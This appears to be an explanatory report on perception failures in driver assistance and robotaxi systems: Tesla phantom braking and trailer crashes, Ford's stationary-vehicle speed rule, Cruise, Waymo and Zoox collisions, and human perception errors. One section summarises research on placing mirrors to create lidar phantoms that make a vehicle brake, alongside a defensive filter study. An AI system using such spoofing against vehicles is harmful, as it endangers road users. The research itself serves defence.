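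NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It reasoned that the braking did not close the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision. The arithmetic supports this when the driver behind keeps a normal distance. If a car slows by 20 miles an hour over three seconds and the driver behind does not react, the gap shrinks by 13 metres. At 70 miles an hour, a driver two seconds behind starts with a gap of 63 metres. A driver half a second behind starts with less than 16 metres and would end up about 2 metres from the bumper, with the gap still closing. Oboril and colleagues likewise calculated that a brief false alarm on a motorway is dangerous mainly when the next car is very close.

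If Teslas had produced crash reports at the same rate as the 3 million Hondas, there would have been about 11 in this investigation. But the two cases involve different kinds of braking. Honda's emergency system is designed to brake hard, whereas NHTSA's closing paper on Tesla treats automatic emergency braking as separate from the alleged defect. Two years earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) had defined the defect to include unnecessary emergency braking by the Autopilot system. The absence of collisions is good evidence about slowdowns under cruise control but weaker evidence about the harshest events that owners reported.

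### What the complaints can show

The number of complaints followed the news as well as the cars. The Washington Post reported in early February 2022 that owners had filed 107 complaints in three months, compared with 34 in the 22 months before. NHTSA later observed that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, with media coverage and with the opening of its own investigation. Its papers give these running totals:

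| Date | Complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | 354 in the opening paper, 314 in the closing paper |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

NHTSA has not explained why the two figures for February 2022 differ. It may have removed duplicates or complaints about something else. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives 300, which is probably rounded. The difference is about a tenth of the total and matters little compared with the later increase. The count at least doubled in the eleven weeks after the investigation opened, when the investigation was headline news.

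Tesla's own review is better evidence that the slowdowns were real than complaints, which publicity can encourage. In a 2024 letter, NHTSA referred to 148 video clips that an internal Tesla investigation had classed as false-positive slowdowns, and asked for the speed and deceleration in each. For individual complaints, NHTSA also asked which "target" the software had detected, which is the information needed to find out whether shadows were to blame.

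Tesla sent its final response in October 2024 with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) for the parts it had marked as business information. NHTSA did not identify the detected targets in its closing paper.

Without that information, shadows are only the drivers' explanation for the braking. A driver whose car brakes on an empty road will look for a reason, and on a sunny day a shadow may be the only visible candidate. The closing paper also does not give the share of complaints that mentioned shadows or how often shadows are present in ordinary driving. Finding shadows in 60 per cent of complaints, for example, would be weak evidence if they were also present in 60 per cent of sunny motorway driving. Repeated braking at one spot in sunshine, but never under cloud, would be persuasive evidence that shadows were the cause.

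The link to the removal of radar is somewhat stronger. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the move to cameras in mid-2021. Electrek reported that owners of older Model 3 and Model Y cars also noticed more phantom braking after the camera-only software update. If their accounts are right, a fault in newly built cars is a less likely cause, because only the software in these older cars had changed. One owner who had driven three Teslas told The Washington Post that a 2017 Model X had rarely braked for nothing, while a camera-only Model Y did so every day.

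Even so, the update changed the software as well as removing a sensor, and other faults occurred in the same period. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew a new version of Full Self-Driving within a day because of false collision warnings. Musk traced the problem to an interaction with a power-saving mode, according to InsideEVs. Neither a shadow nor a missing radar would explain that software fault, but it contributed to the same wave of complaints.

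Tesla released firmware updates in February and March 2022 to address unexpected slowing, but they did not end it at once. At least 424 of the 1,182 complaints reached NHTSA after 4 May 2022, although some may have described earlier events. A report from that September, reproduced as vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11483916* (2022), clearly describes a later event. On an empty stretch of the I-5 freeway, a 2021 Model 3 running newer software came over a crest, sounded its emergency braking alert and braked at full power. The driver mentioned bright sun, a temperature of 98 degrees Fahrenheit (37 Celsius) and mirages on the road, and had not experienced this with earlier software that used radar.

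The problem then faded, with NHTSA counting 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some of the decline may be due to waning publicity, and some owners may have stopped using the features or given up complaining. But the cars were still on the road, and such a steep fall probably also reflects better software. Tesla made this improvement without putting radar back in these cars, which supports Karpathy's view that cameras could eventually do the job, though not the decision to switch in 2021.

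NHTSA stated that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and it reserved the right to act later. It did not assess newer models. Its 2024 letter had asked Tesla for data on 2023 and 2024 cars as a comparison, but the closing paper contains no figures for them. There also appears to be no public count of phantom braking by Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA found a low hazard in the older cars partly because drivers pressed the accelerator within a second or two, which nobody can do in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat.

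## Trucks across the road that the system did not see

In two fatal crashes in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove at highway speed, without braking, into the side of a trailer that was crossing the road. Missing a trailer is the opposite error to phantom braking, but some of the measures that stop a car from braking for a bridge also make it less likely to brake for a trailer.

### Williston, May 2016

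At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a four-lane divided highway near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 miles an hour, 9 above the speed limit, and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear, and the sun was high and behind the car. The road was straight, with a crest about 345 metres before the intersection. The car was travelling at 74 miles an hour, which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

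The truck blocked the car's lane for much less time than that. The car struck it about 14 metres behind its front bumper. If the truck was turning at 10 to 15 miles an hour, its front had entered the car's path only two or three seconds earlier. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed 78 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.4 seconds before braking. A system that braked only once the truck was in the car's lane might not have stopped in time, though it would have hit the trailer more slowly. To stop with room to spare, the system had to recognise the truck while the truck was still crossing the median or the other lane.

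The car's log contains no sign that the system ever identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but it detected none in the last 95 seconds. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated.

The driver did not react either. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles an hour, almost two minutes before the crash. The NTSB could not establish why the driver was inattentive. The truck driver, who should have given way, also had a clear view of the car. But a witness driving behind the truck noticed the danger and thought the Tesla would need to slow down.

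The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for so long.

### Contrast, design or radar

Tesla said publicly in June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Elon Musk added on Twitter that the radar ignores anything that looks like an overhead sign, to avoid false braking. Mobileye, which supplied the car's camera system, said automatic braking of that generation was designed for rear-end collisions and not for vehicles crossing the road.

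The investigators supported only Mobileye's explanation. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It cited work by NHTSA, which had asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their automatic braking. None said that their systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither car responded effectively to a target vehicle crossing its path. If these systems failed with ordinary crossing targets, the failure at Williston did not require a bright sky.

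The sky may still have made detection harder. The witness said glare was not a problem, but a pale trailer can blend into a pale sky without glare. Low contrast is a weaker explanation for missing the truck's cab, its wheels and the dark gap under the trailer. A picture from the car's camera could have settled the question, but the images investigators recovered came from an unrelated event before the crash.

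Musk's explanation fits the geometry of the crash. Judging by the scrapes on the car, the underside of the trailer was about level with the bonnet, roughly 90 centimetres above the road, so the trailer resembled a low bridge, with a flat surface above a gap. It was also moving almost at right angles to the radar beam, so its echo would have looked stationary, like the echoes from bridges and signs that the software discounts. But the NTSB's account includes no radar readings to confirm this.

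These explanations are compatible, and a design rule described by the NTSB shows how they could have combined. The cruise control's emergency braking could respond to an object that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. If the camera missed the trailer, or the software dismissed the radar echo as a road sign, the car would not brake.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

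On 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a driveway in Delray Beach and crossed in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car was travelling at nearly 70 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 55. It went under the trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's 2020 report found that the driver had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before impact, and that the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last 8 seconds. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

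Tesla told the investigators that its vision system did not consistently detect the truck and track it as an object or a threat. This suggests a different failure from the one at Williston, where the log contained no detection of the truck. If the system detected the truck in some frames but not in others, a later step that required a steady track may have discarded those detections. This account comes from the manufacturer, though, and does not include the number of frames in which the system detected the truck.

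This crash happened at 6:17 a.m., about 25 minutes before sunrise, so a bright sky could not have caused it. Tesla had by then replaced Mobileye's detector with its own software, which rules out that detector too. In 2016 Tesla had planned to let radar trigger braking by itself, and such braking could in principle have responded to a trailer that the camera missed. Two detectors from different developers failed on the same kind of object, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as too little training on trailers seen from the side or a radar filter that discounted stationary echoes.

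Restricting where Autopilot could operate could also have prevented these crashes. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses. The software did not enforce this. It classed the highway at Williston as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed Autopilot to travel there at up to 90 miles an hour. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Using a map to limit Autopilot to limited-access roads would have kept it off in both places, although an inattentive driver could still have crashed without it.

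### A familiar object in an unfamiliar pose

On 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 in Taiwan ran into the roof of a box truck that was lying on its side across a motorway. Traffic-camera footage shows the crash clearly, but the cause is uncertain because the claim that Autopilot was on comes from press reports of what the driver said, and no log appears to be public. In the footage, the surface facing the car is a large pale rectangle without the wheels, lights or number plate that mark the back of a truck in most training pictures, so it would have been an unusual input for a detector.

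*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether changing an object's pose is enough to make a trained network misclassify it. The experiment used three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, mostly vehicles, rendered in many positions and rotations. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97 per cent of possible poses. For example, it classified a school bus on its side as a snowplough.

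Other networks also failed on most of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9 per cent of them, and ResNet-50, another classifier, misclassified 99.4 per cent. YOLOv3, which detects objects as well as labelling them and was trained on a different set of photographs, failed on 75.5 per cent.

Most of the possible poses give views that a driver would never have, such as a bus from directly below, so the 97 per cent is not an estimate of errors on the road. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the experiment on the boundary between deliberate attacks and ordinary situations that differ from the training data. An attacker could search for the worst pose, but trucks usually overturn onto one side or the other, and developers could add pictures of both positions to the training set.

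Newer networks do better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 of them and found that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 per cent when objects were not upright. For the best network, which was trained on far more images, accuracy fell by only 14.5 per cent. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka et al., 2024) tested general-purpose models and found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were still unreliable, but Gemini 1.5 did very well. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so trained networks can clearly recognise an overturned truck. It is less certain that the network in a car can, since it must run many times a second on a small computer.

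### How a large object can go undetected

A car that mistakes an overturned truck for a snowplough may still stop, because it has detected an obstacle. The danger is greater when the detector reports no object at all, which can happen because of how it uses its list of classes.

A typical detector gives each region of the image a separate score for every class and keeps the region only if at least one score passes a threshold. Suppose the side of a trailer scores 0.35 for "truck", 0.30 for "bus" and 0.20 for "building", with a threshold of 0.5. If the scores are probabilities and an object can belong to only one class, they add up to an 85 per cent chance that something large is there. But because that probability is split between classes, no single score reaches 0.5, so the software drops the region and reports an empty road to the planner.

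Training can strengthen this effect. People draw boxes around the objects on the list, and training usually penalises the network for detecting anything elsewhere in the picture. If the pictures contain an unlisted object, or a truck that nobody labelled because it was on its side, the network learns to ignore it.

A trailer's size can also make it harder to detect. A trailer 16 metres long and 30 metres away spans about 30 degrees, more than half the width of a 50-degree camera view. Much of that area is plain painted metal, which has few of the features that distinguish a truck from a wall or the sky.

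A person can tell that something large is blocking the road without recognizing what it is, because it hides the road behind it and looks larger as the car approaches. The rate at which it appears to grow also gives the time left before impact. If an object's width in the view increases by about 5 per cent in a tenth of a second, the car will reach it in about 2 seconds, whatever the object's type or size. Software can make the same calculation, but a bridge over the road also appears to grow, and a blank surface has few points to measure.

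Uber's system in Tempe did not have this weakness, because it kept unknown objects on its list as "other". Some newer designs detect whether space is occupied, which doesn't require labeling the object.

### The cost of fewer false alarms

Manufacturers rarely explain how they balance false alarms against missed obstacles. Ford did so after two fatal crashes in 2024, described in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that allows hands-free driving on some highways, hit a stationary car at night. The Ford was travelling at about 75 miles an hour in San Antonio and 72 in Philadelphia. Three people died, and the vehicles recorded no braking or steering by the drivers or the system before impact.

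Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have detected but never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design to avoid phantom braking for signs, overpasses and bridge abutments. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65-mph limit.

The rule is an engineer's decision rather than a failure of trained perception. It also applies at the speeds where a driver most needs help. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour and 80 metres from 75.

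The Ford's automatic emergency braking has no such speed limit, but it requires high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence in conditions like those of the two crashes, which included high speed, darkness and a stationary target.

Requiring two sensors to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms but makes the car miss more stopped vehicles. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor alone raises a false alarm at one bridge in 100 and misses one stopped vehicle in 10, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, false alarms fall to one bridge in 10,000. But the car detects only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of stopped vehicles, so it misses 19 per cent, nearly twice as many as with one sensor. Because stopped vehicles are much rarer than bridges,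 the owner will notice the improvement every week but may never encounter a missed vehicle.

In each crash, the driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary cars moments earlier, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB found that the Ford driver in San Antonio was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and that the one in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.

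### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA's current investigation of Full Self-Driving concerns cars that rely on cameras alone, so a radar filter cannot have caused the crashes. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that the agency will examine.

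The alleged defect is in the part of the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this check when it began removing radar in 2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency mentions glare and "airborne obscurants", which include dust and fog.

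Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, according to NHTSA, the software either lost track of a vehicle in the car's path or never detected it. The back of a vehicle is probably the most common object in any driving system's training data, so an unfamiliar pose or a missing object class is an unlikely explanation. The failure seems to have begun with a poor camera image that the software did not recognise as poor. A detector that finds nothing in a washed-out image gives the same output as it would on an empty road, so the software needs a separate measure of visibility to tell the two apart.

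Losing track of a vehicle is a different fault from never detecting it. If the software had already tracked the vehicle, it had evidence that something was ahead, and could have slowed down when the vehicle disappeared into the glare. NHTSA does not say how many of the crashes were of each kind.

Tesla began developing an update to the visibility check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the paper that closed the earlier stage of the case, the agency also noted that Tesla had publicly claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the camera sensors, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The count of nine crashes may be too low, because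 Tesla said that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

Cars using driver assistance software from companies other than Tesla have also hit vehicles in their path. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, software that owners add to their cars with a device made by comma.ai. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that all five cars ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. The agency's early view is that the software may not have adequately detected or responded to those vehicles, so it is unclear whether perception or a later step failed.

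The public record of the newest Tesla crashes is even less detailed. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal filings in November 2026, but the filings are redacted. In another recent case, a Tesla hit a California Highway Patrol car and injured two people. The driver said he had been asleep with self-driving on, according to *Tesla driver claims he was asleep on self-driving before hitting CHP cruiser* (Viviani, 2026). If that is true, neither the software nor the driver responded to a police car in the road.

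## Robotaxis with lidar: a bus, a towed pickup and a utility pole

Better sensors would prevent some of the errors described so far. A lidar gets no reflection from the moon, for example. But robotaxis that carry lidar and radar as well as cameras have also driven into large, plainly visible objects. A Cruise car hit a city bus in March 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck that December, and another Waymo car hit a utility pole in May 2024. Nobody was hurt. The companies say the cars detected all three objects but misjudged them. Their accounts are most of the available evidence, because neither company has published a log as detailed as the one from Tempe.

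### A bus in two sections

On 23 March 2023, a bus pulled out from a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless Cruise car and then slowed to a halt. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 miles an hour. The bus was articulated, meaning it had two sections connected by a joint that let it bend in the middle.

Cruise explained the error in a recall report to the regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The car detected both sections of the bus as it left the stop. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow. Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear.

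The assumption is reasonable while both sections are visible. The front section steers and the rear follows. When the front swings out, the rear cuts the corner a moment later, so software that tracked only the rear would predict its path badly.

But the joint constrains both sections. The front of a bus cannot drive on while the rear slows down, so Cruise's software should have used its measurements of the rear to correct its estimate of the hidden front. Instead, it apparently predicted the rear's motion only from the front's, so its guess about the hidden front overrode its measurements of the visible rear.

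A prediction usually has to stay wrong for some time to cause a crash like this. Suppose the car and the bus are both travelling at 20 miles an hour, 12 metres apart, when the bus starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared. The bus takes 20 metres to stop, so the car has 32 metres in which to stop. If the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs only 10 metres. It could therefore keep its speed for nearly two and a half seconds after the bus starts to brake and still avoid a collision.

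According to Cruise, the error occurred only if the bus slowed within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view. This suggests that the software then dropped its assumption about the hidden section and relied on the rear again. It would also explain why Cruise's cars met articulated buses every day without hitting them. The company reported no other collision of this kind in more than 1 million driverless miles. But that figure overstates how well the faulty software had been tested, because Cruise introduced the fault in a release on 12 January, only ten weeks before the crash.

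Uber's software in Tempe discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her label changed. Cruise's software made nearly the opposite mistake. It kept track of something it could no longer detect, which is part of object permanence, but then relied on its prediction instead of new evidence. With a cruder model that treated the rear of the bus as a separate vehicle, the car would probably have braked in time. Cruise did not say publicly whether its engineers wrote the faulty rule by hand or a network learned it.

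### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car with no passengers came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. Waymo described the collision in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

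A towed vehicle normally swings into line behind the vehicle pulling it. This pickup did not, because it was facing backwards and its front wheels, which were at the trailing end, were turned. If those wheels are turned by 20 degrees, they can roll straight down the road only when the pickup's body is at 20 degrees to it, so the pickup settles at that angle. With 3.5 metres between the towed end and the turned wheels, the trailing end would be 1.2 metres off to one side.

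Driving software has good reason to use a vehicle's orientation to predict its motion. Wheels roll forwards, not sideways, so a vehicle at an angle to its lane is usually about to leave it. A vehicle heading 20 degrees to the left of its lane at 22 miles an hour moves towards the next lane at 3.4 metres a second and covers the width of a typical lane in about a second. Its orientation can reveal the move before its position has changed much.

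With the pickup, this cue was misleading. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. Waymo did not publish the path that the software had predicted, but the positions of the vehicles suggest one. The pickup's leading end was attached to the tow truck in the middle lane, and its trailing end was in the Waymo's lane. If the software assumed that the pickup would travel along the line of its body, or that it would swing into line behind the tow truck, it would have predicted a move to the left, out of the Waymo's lane.

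The car could have detected the mistake from its own measurements. The pickup kept the same angle and lane position as it moved, so a prediction that it was about to move left would have failed repeatedly. Software that compared its recent predictions with what happened next could have stopped relying on the pickup's orientation and instead extended the path it had measured for the truck, which ran straight along the road, partly in the Waymo's lane.

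The tow truck did not stop after the collision, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The pickup was still at the same angle and partly in the travel lane. The second car had the same fault as the first, because Waymo did not start updating its software until nine days later. Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions a warning from the first car to the second.

Waymo described this towing arrangement as exceptionally rare, which is probably true. But the second collision suggests that its cars were likely to hit such a pickup when they met one, although Waymo did not report whether any of its other cars passed the pickup safely.

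### A car that stopped at the edge of the lane

A collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 also began with a wrong prediction. An empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, which Amazon owns, was approaching a passenger car coming towards its lane from the side. According to a company statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi predicted that the car would continue, so it slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit it.

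In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (NHTSA, 2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would enter the robotaxi's lane. A driver edging out of a driveway may pull out or wait, and other people often can't tell which. The software's mistake was to rely on its prediction and choose a manoeuvre that was safe only if the other driver pulled out.

Steering right makes sense if the other car keeps moving, because the robotaxi can pass behind it. If the car stops, steering right takes the robotaxi towards it. Even if the software correctly gives the car a 95 per cent chance of continuing, the car will stop in about one such encounter in 20. Slowing down early without changing direction is safer because it works whether the other driver goes or waits.

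Zoox found in simulations that the problem occurred only above 40 miles an hour. Stopping distance helps to explain this, because a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour and 29 metres from 45. At lower speeds, the robotaxi has more chance to recover after it detects that the other car has stopped.

Zoox publicly described the other car as "quickly approaching", but its recall report describes the defect as a response to vehicles that creep forward and then halt. A fast approach would make the prediction more reasonable, because a driver who creeps forward is often waiting for a gap.

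### A pole that the car had detected

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car going to pick up a passenger in Phoenix drove along an alley with wooden utility poles on both sides. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reported that the poles stood level with the road rather than on a kerb, and that yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. The car hit one of the poles at 8 miles an hour as it pulled over.

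The car had not missed the pole. In its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo explained that such a collision could happen only if four things were true at once:

- the pole was within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface;
- the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example while it was pulling over;
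- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo's report does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would cause. A driving system needs some estimate of this kind because plastic bags, leaves and long grass can also reflect laser pulses. Waymo's perception system mistakenly rated a wooden pole as if hitting it would do little harm. This was a perception error, but software can score only what it has detected, so the error was similar to a wrong label, not a false negative.

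The four conditions help explain why the fault did not appear earlier in the alley. While the car stayed between the yellow stripes, no poles were in its path, so the low score had no effect. In many other places, a mapped kerb or a car parked beside the pole would have kept the robotaxi away from the pole.

Waymo changed its software and added a hard road edge to its map between such poles and the driveable surface. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicle safety, calls the map change a workaround, arguing that the old map was correct because the whole surface of the alley is driveable. This criticism is persuasive, because the added edge keeps the car away from poles that Waymo has mapped but does not help the software judge a solid object that is missing from the map.

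A car should also need less evidence to steer around an object than to brake hard for one. Hard braking in fast traffic risks a rear-end collision, but a car choosing where to pull over at 8 miles an hour loses almost nothing by avoiding anything that might be solid. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs only about 2 metres to stop. Waymo has not published how its software used the score, so it is unclear whether the software made this distinction.

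Collisions with chains and gates across a road are different because the sensors may have been partly to blame. Waymo's cars hit such barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The company attributed the collisions to how the system had detected the barrier or how it had responded, but did not say how many had each cause.

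A thin chain is much harder for lidar to detect than a pole. If a lidar's beams are 0.35 degrees apart, a pole 30 centimetres wide at 10 metres would reflect about five beams in every row that reached it. At 20 metres, the rows would be about 12 centimetres apart, so a chain 2 centimetres thick could hang between two of them and return almost nothing. More closely spaced beams would help the car detect the chain, but they would not help with a pole it had already detected.

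NHTSA told Waymo in a letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), that several of the company's incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It also asked how the system handles normally stationary objects that are moving when the car detects them, such as objects on a trailer. The Tesla that followed a truck loaded with traffic lights had trouble with such objects.

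### Phantoms in a mirror

Lidar can also put an object in the wrong place, because it calculates positions as if every pulse travelled in a straight line. Suppose a pulse travels 10 metres to a mirror at the roadside, bounces off, hits a parked car 5 metres from the mirror, and returns by the same route. The lidar correctly measures a path of 15 metres, but it places the car 15 metres away in the direction of the mirror. There may be only empty road there, so real reflections can produce a false positive.

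Mirrors fool people too, as in mirror mazes. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examined how an attacker could place mirrors to deceive a self-driving car, and notes that robotics researchers have long known that mirrors cause trouble for lidar mapping. In the study's tests with a real vehicle, a mirror created a phantom that made the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) designed a filter to remove these phantoms and tested it on nine recordings from the earlier experiments. In each, a vehicle with a lidar on its roof drove towards a mirror at about 8 kilometres an hour. The mirrors, which measured 0.18 to 0.6 square metres, reflected the approaching vehicle, so the phantom was a copy of that vehicle.

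The phantom appeared in 216 scans. Bouferroum and colleagues ran two trained lidar detectors on them and counted how often each labelled the phantom as a car:

| Detector | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 13 of 216 scans (6 per cent) | 0 |
| PointPillars | 4 of 216 scans (2 per cent) | 0 |

Those rates are low, but CenterPoint's highest score for the phantom was 0.705, about the same as its median score for real objects.

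Autoware, the open-source driving system the researchers used, stops for any obstacle in its path, so a phantom can also stop the vehicle without being labelled as a car. In the three recordings with the largest mirror, a tracked phantom overlapped the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans, which could have made the vehicle stop. With the filter, this overlap occurred in only one scan. The label rates therefore greatly understate how often a phantom could affect the vehicle.

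The filter, which contains no trained network, searches each scan for flat surfaces that could be mirrors and examines whatever the lidar has placed behind them. A mirror is opaque, so a pulse cannot have passed through it to a real object behind it. The phantom is also unusually dim, because the mirror absorbs or scatters some of the light on the way out and on the way back. If the evidence persists over several scans, the filter deletes the phantom's points before they reach the detector.

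The filter removed 96 per cent of the phantom's points and only 483 of the 22.9 million other points. CenterPoint detected 3,296 real objects in the unfiltered scans and still detected 3,275 of them after filtering.

Bouferroum and colleagues also had Autoware drive a simulated car past a mirror. The car stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without the filter and in none with it. In five more drives without the filter, a second car followed the first and hit it every time, although most stops in the earlier drives had lasted only about a second.

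The filter's main drawback is delay. It holds back suspicious points until it has enough evidence, and in the simulation those points reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 6 metres in that time. The filter held back only about 5 per cent of the points in a typical scan, but these could include points from a real obstacle.

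These results apply to flat, stationary mirrors and an open-source system, so they do not show how often a mirror would fool a commercial robotaxi that also checks its cameras and radar. Robotaxis are more likely to meet reflections from glass buildings and wet roads than from an attacker's mirror. In one of the few checks outside the staged scenes, Bouferroum and colleagues ran the filter on two recordings of ordinary city driving. It removed nothing from the vehicle's path, even when the vehicle passed a row of shopfronts. They have not yet tested the filter specifically on glass façades or wet roads.

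## Whether human drivers make the same mistakes

Human drivers also misperceive the road, often fatally, and some of their errors resemble those of driving systems. The systems' errors seem bizarre because most people assume that a human driver would never make them.

### What human drivers get wrong

Many drivers have pulled out of a side road into the path of a motorcycle that was in plain view. Researchers call this a "looked but failed to see" crash. According to *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions*, the drivers typically report that they checked the road carefully, and most of these crashes happen at urban T-junctions without traffic lights.

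*The 'Saw but Forgot' error* cites a British study in which more than a quarter of fatal motorcycle crashes, or about 90 deaths a year, involved another road user moving into the motorcyclist's path, usually at a junction. It also reports that poor scanning of the traffic by the other driver contributed to 63 per cent of European crashes between a powered two-wheeler, such as a motorcycle or moped, and another vehicle. The paper estimates that crashes of this type may kill around 100,000 people a year worldwide. These figures probably include drivers who never looked, or who saw the motorcycle and misjudged the gap, so they overstate how often drivers look and fail to see.

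One explanation is inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something visible while attending to something else. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. A driver who is looking for cars may miss a motorcycle in the same way. *Analysis of the Relationship between Turning Signal Detection and Motorcycle Driver's Characteristics* adds that motorcycles are small and that drivers expect them less because they are less common.

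*The 'Saw but Forgot' error* suggests another explanation, that some drivers see the motorcycle but forget it before they pull out, which would be the human equivalent of a lost track. Drivers' own accounts can't settle which explanation is right. *The illusion of absence* notes that drivers often say the other road user seemed to appear out of nowhere, but a driver who may be to blame has a reason to say so.

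People also misjudge when an approaching vehicle will arrive. In the experiments in *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors*, participants expected small objects to arrive later than large ones that would actually arrive at the same time. A driver with this bias may think there is time to pull out in front of a motorcycle when there is not. Participants also neglected acceleration, judging the arrival of an object that had gone out of view as if it had kept a constant speed.

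Large vehicles can mislead people in the opposite direction. A train or an aircraft seems to move more slowly than a small object travelling at the same speed, according to *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*. People fix their eyes further back on a large object, which may explain the illusion. In one study, it disappeared when researchers put dots on the front of the objects to draw people's eyes there.

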